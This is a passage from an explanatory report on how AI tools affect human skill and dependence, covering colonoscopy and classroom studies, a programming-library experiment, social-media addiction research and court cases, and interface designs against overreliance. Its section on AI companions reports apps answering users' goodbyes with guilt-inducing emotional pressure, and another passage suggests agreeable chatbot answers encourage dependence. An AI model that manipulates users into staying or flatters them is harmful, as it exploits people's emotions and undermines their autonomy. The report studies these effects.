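Such doctors are unlikely to have lost the ability itself in three months, since they still did nearly half of their examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when they had AI assistance. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's marker may search less actively without it.

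The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come in. The largest falls were at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, so part of the fall could be chance.

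The results with the AI switched on make the explanation less certain still. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the original 28.4%, although this smaller fall could be due to chance. A randomised trial of the same system found that it raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If it did the same here, we would expect a rate of about 21% without it (25.3 ÷ 1.2), close to the 22.4% that the doctors achieved. On this calculation, they need not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue instead that such trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. We can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

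Some doctors dispute that a fall would be worrying. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation", because doctors who trust the AI to spot growths may spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging what they find. They consider this safe if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. However, the Polish figures show no obvious gain from such a shift, since detection with the AI didn't rise above its earlier level. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to this and other letters that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses.

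### Two longer studies of colonoscopy

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and together they did 5,013 colonoscopies. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure is related to adenoma detection but is less well tested.

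| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' final results were almost the same as their starting results. The experienced doctors' results changed little throughout. Their final result is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a modest loss is possible.

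Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be real but temporary, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost ability.

The result for the inexperienced group is harder to interpret. Their final unaided examinations came an average of about 17 months after their first ones, and early-career doctors might be expected to improve in that time anyway. Without a comparison group that never used AI, the study can't show whether they learned less than they would have without it. Three of the seven also did no more than 25 examinations in the last phase.

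A Japanese study came closer to the Polish conditions. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analyses 4,712 matched patients from 2021 to 2023 at a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline. According to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study included 53 doctors, and those who had started with high detection rates continued to improve without AI. But over three years doctors could also have improved for other reasons, which could hide a small harm.

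*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Together with the Norwegian and Japanese results, that study gives good reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but not to conclude that they are forgetting how to find adenomas. Even less is known about people who learn with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, associate AI-assisted training with better colonoscopies later, but they studied only six doctors.

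### A chatbot and a tutor in a Turkish school

Education researchers can more easily assign people to different tools at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised.

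The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions during practice. Some students had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers had also supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes. The table gives average scores out of 100, calculated from the paper's estimates.

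| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, no help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Both chatbots greatly improved students' practice scores. In the exam, however, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practiced with a textbook and no chatbot. Students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the textbook group, so its guardrails removed the harm without producing a measurable benefit.

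The students couldn't detect these effects. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. AI also narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the gap was as wide as before when they worked without laptops.

GPT Base gave the correct answer only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it "What is the answer?", the message students sent most often. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, therefore tests whether students did worse on the exam because the chatbot's mistakes misled them or because they used it as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking. The mistakes greatly lowered practice scores but had much less effect on the exam. If we take the paper's estimates at face value, about two-thirds of the exam loss (3.5 points of roughly 5.5)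 would have occurred even with a chatbot that was never wrong. The estimate of 3.5 points is too imprecise to rule out zero, but it suggests that more accurate models won't solve the problem.

Practice scores counted towards students' grades, which gave them a reason to ask for answers. They wouldn't have had that reason if they were practising only to learn. Unlike the other chatbot, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and instructions to withhold them, and both differences may have contributed to its advantage in the exam.

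### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin studied people who were already competent but had to learn something new at work. They asked 52 software developers who knew Python to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. According to The Decoder, the others had documentation and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on how Trio works and how to read and find errors in code that uses it.

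The developers with AI scored around 50% on the quiz, compared with around 65% for the others. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, which must mean percentage points, whereas the 17% in the Turkish experiment was a relative fall from a low average. The developers' loss was about 0.74 standard deviations, and the students' was only about 0.2.

The AI group finished in about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the group without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Some AI users asked as many as 15 questions or spent over 30% of the available time writing requests. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them alone.

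The researchers also watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three patterns, average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 39%. These developers handed over all the coding, relied on the assistant more and more, or repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors. In the other three patterns, the averages ranged from 65% to 86%. Some of these developers asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, while others asked for explanations along with the code. The highest scorers let the assistant write the code first and then asked it questions until they understood the code.

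So people can learn from AI-written code if they still work to understand it. But only about four people on average followed each pattern of AI use, and they chose it themselves. A developer who asks good conceptual questions may have scored well with any tool, or with none. The experiment can show that access to AI lowered average scores, but not that using it differently would raise them again.

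Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which may have increased the loss. That is realistic for some jobs, but a developer who expected to maintain the code for years might take more time. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke observes that people have treated their paper as proof that AI makes its users "slower and dumber" and questions whether it is. The paper doesn't show that AI makes users slower, and a lower score on a new library doesn't establish whether the developers lost any skill they already had.

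### Brain activity and self-reports

Goedecke compares the experiment's structure with that of *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a widely reported 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used electroencephalography (EEG) to record the electrical activity in people's brains while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no aid. Activity in different brain regions was less closely coordinated in the ChatGPT group. Critics have objected to the small sample and the researchers' analysis of the recordings.

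We could learn little about lost skill from even a flawless recording, because it measures what people do while they have the tool. Someone who adds up a bill with a calculator presumably works less hard than someone who does it on paper, but may be just as good at arithmetic the next day. The study's session most relevant to skill was the last one, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, but only a minority of participants returned for it.

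The survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues (2025) has a similar limit. Shen and Tamkin report that people in the survey described less mental effort when they used generative AI, but warn that surveys like this can't establish cause. People may give AI the tasks they find dull, or use it on days when they are tired. People also often use a tool because they want to spend less effort.

### When AI tutoring helps

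AI can also improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people studied mathematics with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's hints gained 17%, while those with no help gained less than 2%. The difference in gains between the ChatGPT and human tutor groups could have been due to chance.

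This is consistent with the Turkish result. Students who are stuck with no help may learn almost nothing, so a decent hint can make a large difference. The Turkish students without AI had notes, a textbook and a lesson they had just heard, which are harder to improve on.

*AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a trial in which 54 people studied algorithms with one of three AI systems. One was an ordinary chatbot, and the other two, including AI Cosmos, could not give complete solutions. AI Cosmos produced the largest gains, both for people who started with less knowledge and for those who started with more. The other restricted tutor produced smaller gains, so withholding solutions can't be the only reason AI Cosmos did better. But each group had fewer than 20 people, and the system's developers evaluated it themselves.

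*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* likewise found that an AI mentor that withheld answers could help disadvantaged students manage their own studying. That is useful, though a student can plan better without yet being able to solve harder problems.

Larger collections of studies don't show how long such gains last. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that the effects of AI didn't differ significantly between students who used it for a short time and those who used it for longer. That comparison doesn't show what students can still do months after they stop using it.

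### What the person still has to practise

In the harmful cases, the assistant did the part of the task that people needed to practise. The Turkish students needed to work out how to solve a problem, and the developers needed to understand why their code failed. Where people did that work themselves, as in the better patterns of use in the Trio experiment, AI seems to have done much less harm. The amount of help was a poor guide to the harm, since students with GPT Tutor improved their practice scores far more than those with GPT Base and lost almost nothing in the exam.

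An observer can't judge people's skill from work they finished with AI. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that programmers can produce the same output with AI whether they use it to support their practice or to avoid it. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns were consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who combined AI with practice and excluding those who used it instead of practising.

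Yao's data cover years of real practice, which no classroom experiment does, but nobody assigned the programmers to use AI in a particular way. The ambitious ones may have practised more and also been better to begin with.

We know very little about whether the loss of skill lasts. The Turkish students took each exam immediately after practising, and the developers took the quiz right after finishing the tasks. A student who scores five points lower might catch up by revising before the end of term. But mathematics builds on itself, so a student who hasn't learned one topic may need the chatbot more for the next. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to keep students in their randomly assigned groups for several topics, then test them all without AI months later.

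## Is the dependence chosen or engineered?

A student who gets answers from a chatbot for one topic, and then needs it for the next, has become a little dependent on it. One view is that she chose this, because each time she preferred a quick answer to practice. Another is that the company caused it by offering free, finished answers when she was most tempted to take them. Both explanations can fit the same behavior, so telling them apart takes evidence beyond how much she uses the chatbot.

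### The case that people choose it

People hand over tasks because it saves effort and they like the result. The best-known economic version of this view is the theory of rational addiction, which Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988. It assumes that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and that the person takes this into account from the start. A programmer who adopts a coding assistant may foresee that in two years she will hate working without it, and may still reasonably decide that the faster work is worth it.

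On this view, depending on something is not evidence of harm. Many people can't manage without glasses, and a family that moves to the countryside soon depends on its car. The company's intent also matters little, since people will come to depend on a better product whether or not the company wanted them to. An outsider who calls the habit a problem may only be replacing the user's preferences with his own.

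The theory makes the testable prediction that smokers will smoke less now if they learn that cigarettes will cost more next year, because a weaker habit will be cheaper to keep up.

### The case that companies build it

The argument that dependence is engineered starts from the gap between what people plan and what they do. Someone who opens a video app for five minutes and stays for forty chose to watch each video, but would not have chosen beforehand to stay that long. A large company can test thousands of designs on its users and keep the ones that lead people to watch for longer than they planned, even if nobody there set out to exploit a weakness.

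The company can also make leaving harder, which economists call lock-in. After a year, an assistant may hold a user's files, instructions and history in a form that no rival can read. The user may then stay even if a rival is slightly better. Staying is voluntary in that the user picks the best option, but the company has made the alternatives worse. The company can also plan years ahead, selling the product cheaply now and raising the price once people rely on it, while the user decides only whether to use it that evening.

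### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence help to separate the two accounts, though each can mislead.

| Test | Points towards choice | Points towards engineering | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective endorsement | People who understand their reliance approve of it | People disapprove once they understand it | People often can't see what a tool has changed |
| Offered limits | People ignore an easy way to restrict their own use | People take it and use the product less | Those who overrate their self-control won't think they need a limit |
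| Cost of leaving | People would lose something useful | People face obstacles that the company added | Other people's habits can also make leaving costly |
| What the company knew | It had good reason to think users were content | It knew they wanted to stop and designed for their lapses | Knowledge affects blame, but doesn't show how dependent anyone is |

### What people do when offered limits

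For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set a daily limit on each. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override a limit on the spot.

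Participants weren't paid to set limits on their use, but 78% set limits tight enough to restrict it and kept them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the limit-setting feature for three weeks, which people who always do what they planned would have no reason to do.

The researchers also offered another randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they still used them for 19 fewer minutes a day over the next three weeks, and 12 fewer over the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had made people want them less, as we would expect if use is partly habit.

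This second experiment also tested rational addiction, because participants learned about the payments three weeks before the payments began. A far-sighted person would have started cutting down during those weeks, since a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. Participants cut down by only about 12% as much as the model predicts for such people, and may not have cut down at all. Yet they correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect on their use. Their failure to act on that understanding is hard to reconcile with Becker and Murphy's consumer.

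### How much use comes from lapses

To estimate how much of people's use came from lapses of self-control, Allcott and colleagues combined the two experiments in a model. A lapse here means using an app more today than one would have chosen in advance. They assumed that the limits removed all such lapses, so that the lapses directly added 22 minutes a day. But those extra minutes also strengthen the habit, which adds more minutes later. If every extra minute of regular use eventually adds another 0.54 minutes, the total is:

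22 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … ≈ 22 / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 48 minutes a day

The model's estimate is 48 minutes, or 31% of people's use. The true share would be higher if the limits didn't prevent every lapse. We can derive the 0.54 from the two totals, but the full model instead uses a stock of past use that fades over time.

People vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that lapses added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% wanted no change in their phone time, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. Many people therefore seem to use these apps about as much as they mean to.

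The estimate comes from adults who answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram early in the pandemic, before short videos became widespread on those apps. The surveys also walked people through setting limits to match their ideal use, and the researchers suspect that a plain settings menu would have had less effect. Weighting the sample to better match the country's population raised the estimated share.

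More importantly, the experiment didn't change how the apps worked. The 31% is use that people wouldn't have chosen in advance, but the experiment can't show how much of it companies engineered. Participants also said they ate too much unhealthy food and exercised too little, so some of the problem would probably exist however companies designed their apps. The Netflix experiment, which changed only autoplay, is better evidence about design. The 2026 brief proposes a useful distinction between addictive and merely engaging features, both of which lengthen sessions. A feature is addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more use.

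People can overuse a product and still be much better off with it. People paid to use the apps less reported better concentration and fewer signs of addiction, and their overall wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, though their happiness and life satisfaction didn't detectably change. Allcott and colleagues put the harm from lapses at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. That is less than estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users, which run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

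### Paying for everyone to leave

Researchers usually estimate what a platform is worth to its users by asking how much money someone would need to give it up while everyone else stays. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students this question about TikTok or Instagram. They then asked how much the student would need if the other participating students at their university were also leaving. Finally, they asked whether the student would want payment, or be willing to pay, for all participants at the university, including the student, to leave together for four weeks. They used a method that rewards honest answers with real money, and promised to carry out the mass departure at any university where they could recruit two-thirds of the students.

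The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives the later figures for TikTok. Users valued four weeks of access at $55 on average when everyone else stayed, and at $39 when fewer of their fellow students were on it. But they would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. When non-users were included, the average offer for everyone to leave was $43.

The same people would want $55 to leave TikTok and would pay $24 to see it gone because the two answers compare using the app with different alternatives. If we count a campus without TikTok as zero, using it along with everyone else is worth −$24 to the average user, and being the only one without it is worth −$79, so staying is the better of two bad options. When the researchers asked users why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

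In the 2023 working paper, 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's were worse off, by this measure, because the platform existed. In the published version, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) also find that both platforms benefit users on the standard measure but harm them once the effect on non-users is counted. To check whether students would welcome less phone use in general, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, which people wanted to keep. This doesn't rule out a particular dislike of TikTok. Some students may also want a month's break together without wanting the app to disappear for good.

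Each student in such a trap stays because the others do. This can happen even if the students have no trouble controlling themselves and the company hasn't tricked them, so the trap fits neither account well. A company can still make it harder to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that firms may do so by making non-users more obvious, or by tying messages to a social feed so that someone who leaves one loses the other.

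### What a judge concluded from people's use

Two American courts have recently considered whether people want what social media companies give them. In the antitrust case that Meta won in November 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that the company had let its apps get worse by underinvesting in posts from friends and family, which users said in surveys they wanted more of. The judge replied that friends were posting less, and that people's "actions tell a different story".

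The US District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that Meta was giving its customers what they wanted, relying on two of the company's own experiments. In one, Facebook showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, and the time people spent hardly changed in either group. In the other, Instagram withheld Reels from a control group. People with Reels spent almost 50% more time in the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Reels also carried fewer advertisements, so the shift to Reels cost Meta revenue in the short term.

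The Reels experiment is good evidence that people watch the videos when they have them, and that Meta wasn't driving users away. But Allcott and colleagues found that people often use such apps more than they would have chosen to, so the extra time doesn't show how much of their watching people endorse. The 5% fall in people leaving is more persuasive, because quitting is less likely to be a lapse than watching one more video, although a student afraid of being left out would also stay.

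The experiment with friends' content supports the judge's conclusion less well than he thought. If people spent the same amount of time whichever feed they saw, time spent can't show which one they preferred. Meta could then have used their survey answers to choose the feed while barely reducing time spent, at least when there were enough friends' posts to show.

### What a jury concluded about one user

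By contrast, on 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for the harm their apps had done to a 20-year-old woman, whom the court called K.G.M. She had begun using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and testified that she could hardly concentrate at school because she wanted to look at her feeds. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that half of the award was compensation and half punishment, with Meta responsible for 70%.

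American law generally protects companies from liability for what their users post, so K.G.M.'s lawyers argued that the platforms' design was defective, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. The two courts were answering different questions.

| | Antitrust case | Los Angeles case |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A judge | A jury of twelve |
| Main question | Does Meta hold monopoly power now? | Did defective design cause one woman's distress, and was her compulsive use a substantial factor in it? |
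| Whose use mattered | Americans in general | Someone who started as a young child |
| Outcome | Judgment for Meta | $6 million in damages |

Both decisions could be right, since an app with Reels may be what most adults prefer and still be defective for an 11-year-old. The antitrust judge didn't have to decide whether anyone was addicted, and the jury didn't have to decide what most people prefer.

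The trial also produced evidence about what the companies knew. According to an internal Meta memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. According to another document, winning teenagers meant bringing them in as "tweens". These documents show that Meta knew young children were using Instagram and valued their return, but not that it knew they wanted to stop. K.G.M.'s lawyers argued that other documents showed senior people at both companies were aware of the harm. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked the jury why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. The experiments on limits and on collective traps suggest two reasons.

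A verdict about one person is weak evidence about everyone else. Meta and Google pointed to records of abuse at K.G.M.'s home, and said that her therapist had never noted social media as a cause of her problems. The trial was a test case for about 2,000 pending lawsuits, each with its own facts. (A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that case was about misleading people over children's safety from predators.)

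Neither case was necessarily over. After the Los Angeles verdict, Google said it would appeal and Meta said it was considering its options. In June, Allcott and colleagues still described the law as unsettled. The FTC had also said it was reviewing its options, but the Congressional Research Service warned in *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) that an appeal might be difficult, because a higher court would probably overturn the judge's factual findings only for clear error.

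### Young adults who call themselves dependent

No experiment on chatbots is as informative as the one on screen-time limits, so most of the evidence comes from what users report. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week, and 74 agreed that they were dependent on one. The researchers recruited people through a newsletter for interns and an online panel, so we can't use this result to estimate how common dependence is among young adults.

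The dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. Session length didn't clearly differ between the two groups. Dependent users strongly agreed that they used chatbots to make their lives easier, and they were more enthusiastic about AI in general. Their dependence looks chosen, but some of them also described losses. One got better grades by having AI do the schoolwork and admitted to learning less. Another felt a need to consult a chatbot before making a decision.

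Existing questionnaires, which borrow heavily from addiction research, mostly missed these people. On average, these users disagreed, for example, that they couldn't bear to lose access. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. Their dependence seems to be more a habit of asking the chatbot first than a craving.

Milton and colleagues also asked people how 15 chatbot features affected their use. Only one feature clearly separated the groups. Dependent users were more likely to say they used a chatbot more because it supported their thoughts and feelings. This hints that agreeable answers encourage dependence. But people may not notice what affects them, as with writing assistants, so we can't infer much from the lack of a clear difference on the other 14 features.

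One programmer in the survey had stopped writing most code by hand and felt these skills starting to fade, but also felt pressure to move faster, so hours of unaided work weren't worth the time. If other programmers' use of AI creates that pressure, the programmer is a little like the students on TikTok. But unlike the students, the programmers may be producing something useful with the extra speed.

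### People who feel more capable

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found more support for the view that people choose to rely on AI. The researchers studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through video diaries and interviews of about two hours at home or at work. Google funded the research and employs several of them.

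Most participants felt better able to shape their own lives. A parent in Singapore had learned enough about autism services to judge the clinicians seeing their son. A woman who worked in budgeting saved enough time for two-hour lunches with her colleagues. Mistakes rarely deterred people. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised her a presentation for investors, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to produce one. She kept using it, partly because she credited it with helping her escape a religious cult.

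These people endorse their reliance, but to endorse it reflectively they must also understand it. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory or may reduce later ability. Interviews can't show whether this is happening. The Turkish students who used an ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they risked handing over their judgment. Many of the 51 worried about becoming dependent but didn't plan to change their behavior.

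How much people would lose by stopping depended greatly on the rest of their lives. One American woman had several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. She used a chatbot as her nutritionist, adviser and "big sister", and said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". A teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends used one for administration and lesson planning. Giving it up would cause him some inconvenience, while she would lose much of her support. The chatbot's maker would therefore have far more power over her than over him if it raised the price or changed how the chatbot behaved, even though it didn't cause her isolation.

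### Loneliness and goodbyes

In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT by text or by one of two voices, and for different kinds of conversation. As Milton and colleagues summarise the findings, longer use predicted more loneliness, more emotional dependence and more problematic use. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used it, so the trial can't show that heavy use makes people lonely. Lonely people may have talked to it more. The voices seemed to have some advantage over text at first, but it shrank among the heaviest users, which is some evidence that design and use interact.

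Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found much clearer signs of engineering in apps that offer an AI friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), they examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. The companion answered about four in ten with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with American adults, the most effective of these replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as a neutral reply did. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra messages.

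Manipulative replies to a goodbye are stronger evidence than a long session, because the user has said they want to stop and we don't have to guess what they would have chosen in advance. One of the six apps didn't use these replies at all, so a companion app evidently doesn't need them. However, the audit doesn't show whether the companies wrote them on purpose or their models picked up the pattern in training, and a few more messages don't amount to dependence. The replies also made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that wants to keep customers for years might do better without them.

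### How a chosen habit becomes costly to leave

In most of these cases, people started for good reasons, and several things later made it harder to stop. Suppose a freelance translator pays $20 a month for an AI assistant that saves her ten hours of work each month. She could go back to working alone at any point and lose only those hours, which are worth $300 a month if she values her time at $30 an hour.

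Two years later, she is out of practice, and working alone would take her 16 extra hours instead of ten. Her clients have also come to expect quick delivery, and she would lose $200 of work a month if she slowed down.

| What she would lose by stopping | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Time the assistant originally saved | $300 a month | $300 a month |
| Extra time because she is out of practice | $0 | $180 a month |
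| Work from clients who expect speed | $0 | $200 a month |
| Total | $300 a month | $680 a month |

The assistant has not improved, but she would now pay more than twice as much to keep it. An economist who measured its value by what she would pay would conclude that it had become far more useful. The company could raise the price to $400, more than the assistant was worth to her at the start, and she would still be right to stay.

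She accepted the loss of practice each time she let the assistant do the work, perhaps without noticing. Her clients' expectations came from other translators using similar tools, so she couldn't have prevented them by refusing to use one. The company caused neither problem directly, though it would profit from both. If it also kept her glossaries and past translations in a format that only its software could open, it would directly make it harder for her to leave.

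So she chose the $300 benefit but not her dependence, and the company didn't engineer that dependence either. Practising for an hour a week might have saved her some of the $180, and she would be free to move to a rival if the company let her export her files. But neither would recover the $200, because her clients would still expect the speed.

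## Which assistant designs keep the decision with the user?

Working unaided for an hour a week takes discipline, so some designers have tried to build tools that prompt users to think for themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that tell people more about the system, such as by explaining its advice or showing how certain it is, and those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves. Explanations can make people accept wrong answers as well as right ones, so there is a good case for trying the second kind, though it demands more of the user.

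### Holding back the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgment at the moment of decision and makes a person think. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as such steps. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with AI advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The simulated AI that advised them got the ingredient wrong in a quarter of the meals.

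Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers found no clear difference between these three versions, so the table combines them.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice held back |
|---|---|---|---|
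| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Holding back the advice reduced overreliance but didn't improve performance overall, because people also made less use of good advice. The averages imply that they were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw its advice at once. A gain of 19 points on a quarter of the meals roughly cancels a loss of 5 points on the rest. On these figures, holding back advice raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five:

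19 × error rate > 5 × (1 − error rate)

This is a rough guide, since the small loss could be due to chance and people might behave differently with a better AI. But it suggests that these designs suit unreliable tools, or decisions where following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice.

People tended to dislike what worked. Higher ratings for liking and trust went with worse results when the AI was wrong, and participants found the versions that held back advice more complex. (The average difference in liking was small, at 3.6 compared with 3.8 out of 5, and could be chance.)

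Holding back the advice also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11% of the time with the advice held back, compared with 2% when it was shown at once. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The groups' gains differed only on this harder, two-part answer, and both improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient.

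### Working alone first

Answering first may help only if people have time to form an answer. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to decide a local policy question and justify their decision in an essay, using documents that varied in relevance, trustworthiness and point of view. The researchers gave participants 10 or 30 minutes and varied when they could use a chatbot that had the documents. The table shows average essay scores, which depended mainly on how many valid arguments people made.

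| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Final third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

With only 10 minutes, people who had to start alone and got the chatbot near the end did worst. With 30 minutes, starting alone seemed to help. The differences between the 30-minute groups could be due to chance, but the reversal between the two time limits is unlikely to be.

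Late access also had an advantage over no access. With 30 minutes, both groups made about the same number of arguments, but those who got the chatbot at the end wrote less one-sided essays, presumably because they had formed a view first and then met objections to it. *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes a classroom routine that follows the same order, in which students reason on their own and then consult AI at two set points. Students came to recognise that timing matters, but the paper leaves a systematic comparison of timings to future research.

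### Clarifying questions

An assistant that asks what users want before answering can make them less careful with the answer, even though asking seems to keep more of the decision with them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks with fixed requirements, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a dinner. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke one of the requirements.

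People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. But they spent less time reading each answer (55 seconds on average, compared with 81 for the others) and accepted more of the flawed answers unchanged (52%, compared with 39%).

Most of the extra acceptance came when the flaw concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. In one task, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. An assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves, then follow that preference but miss the deadline. People accepted 60% of answers with such flaws but only 43% of answers with other flaws, close to the rate for people who answered no questions. People seem to have taken a question about a topic as a sign that the assistant had dealt with it.

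Some of the higher acceptance was a real benefit. People who had answered questions also accepted more of the correct answers (76% compared with 61%) and asked for fewer changes to suit their tastes. An assistant could perhaps keep this benefit by repeating the user's requirements beside its answer, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test that.

### Reviewing goals and plans

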